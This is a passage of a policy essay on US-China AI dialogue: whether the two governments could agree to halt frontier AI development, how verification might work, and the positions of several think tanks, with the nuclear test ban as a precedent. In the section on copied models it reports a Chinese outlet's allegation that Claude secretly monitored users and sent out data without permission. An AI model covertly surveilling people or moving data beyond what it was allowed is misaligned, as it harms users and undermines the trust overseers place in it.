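Export controls could also make the two countries want a halt at different times. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and leads by about eight months. With tighter controls and less copying, it thinks the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case. If officials in both countries believe this, the Americans have a reason to wait, since a halt next year would preserve a larger lead than a halt now, and the Chinese should want the halt sooner. IFP argues that a longer lead would make it easier for Washington to justify caution. That may be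 right, but Washington may still put off a halt while it expects its lead to grow.

The new rule might help with a halt, because Chinese companies that rent chips in data centers abroad will be easier to trace if those data centers have to identify their customers. Beijing is unlikely to see the rule as a way to help with a halt.

### The quarrel over copied models

The dispute over distillation worsened after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to take "all necessary measures" in reply, according to The Next Web, and accused Washington of double standards.

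Anthropic says Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to gain access to Claude. On the Chinese side, Yuyuantantian alleged in its post that Claude carried out covert monitoring and sent out data without permission.

Accusations that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation make each government doubt the other's reasons for bringing up safety. Beijing may suspect that an American request for a Chinese company's training records is a search for evidence of copying, and Washington may suspect that a Chinese request to test an American model is an attempt to copy it. Distillation itself is not a reason to reject a halt, since an American halt would leave China with fewer new models to copy.

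In their Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander therefore argue that the safety talks should exclude chip controls, open models and access to American models. Sheehan agrees about chips. If China offered to do more on safety in return for looser controls, he thinks the Americans should walk away, because safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants tighter chip controls but also thinks the safety talks should not cover them.

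Keeping chips out of the talks makes sense for an exchange of information, but a halt agreement would have to address them in some way. Negotiators could perhaps agree to discuss how to count chips but not who may buy them.

### Poor preparation

The failed US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 are the standard example of bad preparation. Washington and Beijing sent delegations with different kinds of expertise, and according to Brookings the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. The two sides did not hold formal talks on AI risks again for more than two years.

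In July 2026, Chinese officials were still trying to find out what the coming AI talks with the United States would cover, partly so they could decide whom to send, Bloomberg reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who discussed AI for the two governments, are both economic officials. They could agree to set up a communication channel, but they would need engineers and lawyers to define what would trigger a halt.

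Still, the mismatch between the delegations at Geneva better explains why that meeting was wasted than why no halt arrangement exists. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits those talks with the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made six months later. Even a badly matched meeting can apparently help produce a result when both leaders want it. In 2026 neither president is known to have told officials to work out a halt arrangement, and better-matched delegations would not have changed that.

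The shortage of people who work on verification is more serious. Supporters of an emergency deal estimate that fewer than 100 people work full time on checking AI agreements. IFP counts "barely 50" in technical verification worldwide and calls that figure optimistic. These are rough estimates of slightly different groups, but both are far smaller than the roughly 1,300 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

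Either government could easily pay for the research if it wanted the option of a halt, so money is not the main reason for the shortage of research. By IFP's figures, a single rack of current AI chips can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI, the US government's testing center, at least $84 million a year. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $84 million in two and a half weeks.

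The lack of tools helps explain why no halt arrangement exists, but the governments could fix that. It also doesn't justify delaying the parts of a halt that need no tools. Officials can define a trigger, decide who answers an alert at night, and promise a reply within a day without new equipment. A short halt in which every listed chip stayed off would not need much new equipment either.

### What the talks should seek

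Experts disagree about how much to ask of the dialogue. Brookings reports that the industry analyst Paul Triolo favors a crisis mechanism. Some experts would accept less than that, and others want more.

| Who | What the talks should produce | State of things in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | A regular exchange of technical practice, without bargaining | Talks in September, and plans to share testing methods |
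| Sheehan | Safer AI in each country, and knowledge of what the other is doing | No published exchange of methods |
| Triolo | A crisis mechanism with red lines | A channel for incidents, but no published red lines |
| McGuire | Modest limits on AI in both countries | None |
| Center for American Progress | Explicit talks on pacing | None announced |
| IFP | Shared guidelines on risk, and preparation for verification | None announced |

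MacCarthy and Schonander make the most modest proposal, which is for technical staff from both governments to meet often and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities. Neither government would promise anything in return for the other's actions. They think red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the two countries have rebuilt some trust. Their precedent is the statement on nuclear weapons, in which each country affirmed something it wanted to do regardless of the other.

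A halt is different because each country would stop only if the other did. The format therefore excludes a halt, at least at first. It also relies on trust growing gradually while AI improves quickly, with no estimate of how long building that trust would take.

Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel," is similar but puts more weight on what each country does at home. He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, and that getting both countries better at building AI safely matters more than having them follow the same rules. He therefore thinks each should share some methods with the other. For instance, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving to an adversary.

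Sheehan expects officials to learn whether the other side understands a risk, though not to believe its promises. People who have worked on a problem talk about it differently from people who have not. This knowledge would help with a halt, because an American alert is more useful if the Chinese official who reads it has studied the same danger. Sheehan is also right that domestic measures come first, because neither government has a clear legal power to stop a training run. But parallel action does not solve the problem of a company that refuses to stop because its foreign rival is still training. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough.

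Triolo does not expect arms control either, but thinks the governments could agree on red lines for cyberattacks, biological weapons, military escalation, model theft and misuse by non-state actors. These may be the easiest limits to agree on because they mostly concern what people do with AI, but for the same reason they would seldom apply to a model still in training. To trigger a halt, a red line would also need a consequence, such as a duty to stop certain work when someone crosses it.

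McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities." MacCarthy and Schonander object that this turns the dialogue into an arms control negotiation. McGuire also wants Washington to keep the largest lead it can, which may be a harder problem, because mutual limits combined with a growing American advantage are close to what Tong Zhao says Chinese strategists fear.

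The Center for American Progress wanted the Americans to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who thinks honestly showing China what American companies observe is a good way to influence the country. The Americans would then ask whether China would consider ways to pace AI. The think tank argues that this requires only that both governments understand the danger, not that they trust each other, and that asking would do little harm compared with never finding out.

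It listed five results the talks could produce. The governments clearly delivered one, the incident channel. They announced a next exchange but did not say it would discuss pacing. They published no definition of a genuine security threat, no commitment to share research on controlling AI, and no joint statement by the presidents on loss of control.

IFP thinks it is too early to decide whether to slow AI down, but wants the US and China to prepare. The two countries would develop guidelines for handling a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and discuss which verification tools each would accept and who would operate them. Without better tools, IFP argues, governments could enforce a deal only through sweeping inspections or by shutting down data centers, so "pacing" AI would in practice mean pausing it. The tools would be useful even if the danger never came, because companies could use them,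 for example, to prove that they had not trained a model on dangerous biological data.

The same document recommends that American intelligence agencies collect information on Chinese regulators and the heads of Chinese AI companies, and that Washington tighten chip controls. Both are easy to defend from an American point of view, and the intelligence would help verify a halt. But a Chinese official who read the whole list might still question whether the invitation to cooperate was sincere.

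The nuclear test ban is a good precedent for starting with verification. In the summer of 1958, before any treaty banned nuclear tests, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six other countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect them. The next year the United States began Project Vela, the detection program that IFP cites as a model for AI. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, and the first Vela satellites were launched days after it took effect. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could detect largely by itself. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on inspections.
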